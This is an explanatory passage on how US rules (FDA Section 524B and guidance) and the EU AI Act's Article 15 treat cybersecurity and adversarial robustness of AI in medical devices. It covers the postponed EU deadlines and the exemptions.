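The main US rules on device security apply to manufacturers. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in effect since March 2023, requires a company seeking permission to sell a "cyber device" to show how it will keep the device secure. The term covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to an attack. The company must have a plan for handling weaknesses found after sale, processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and a list of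 the software's components. Failing to maintain those processes violates the law.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, explains what the agency expects in an application. It is guidance, so companies can meet the law in other ways. The FDA intends to assess whether a device protects the authenticity and integrity of its data, controls access and can receive timely security updates. It applies these objectives to devices that contain AI, but they do not specify how accurate a diagnostic model must remain under attack.

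The FDA addressed the problem more directly in draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. The draft describes several threats, including "model evasion", in which someone alters an input to make a model give a wrong answer. Its recommendations are also not binding.

These rules do little about the fraud scenarios, in which the attacker is a doctor or insurer and the device may be working as its maker intended. A program that an insurer uses only to decide on payment may not count as a medical device.

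### What the EU will require

Article 15 of the AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that the EU adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model fail, which the article calls adversarial examples. The article does not set a particular test or pass mark.

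As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the start date for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm Freshfields also gives the 2028 date. The high-risk rules cover devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Until August 2028, makers still have to comply with existing EU law on medical devices.

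Many products will be exempt from Article 15 for longer. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the 2028 date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A classifier with no defence against PGD could therefore stay on the market for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

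The amended Act also allows the European Commission to limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to particular products if other EU laws already give at least the same protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those limits, so makers of diagnostic software don't yet know how much of Article 15 will apply to them.
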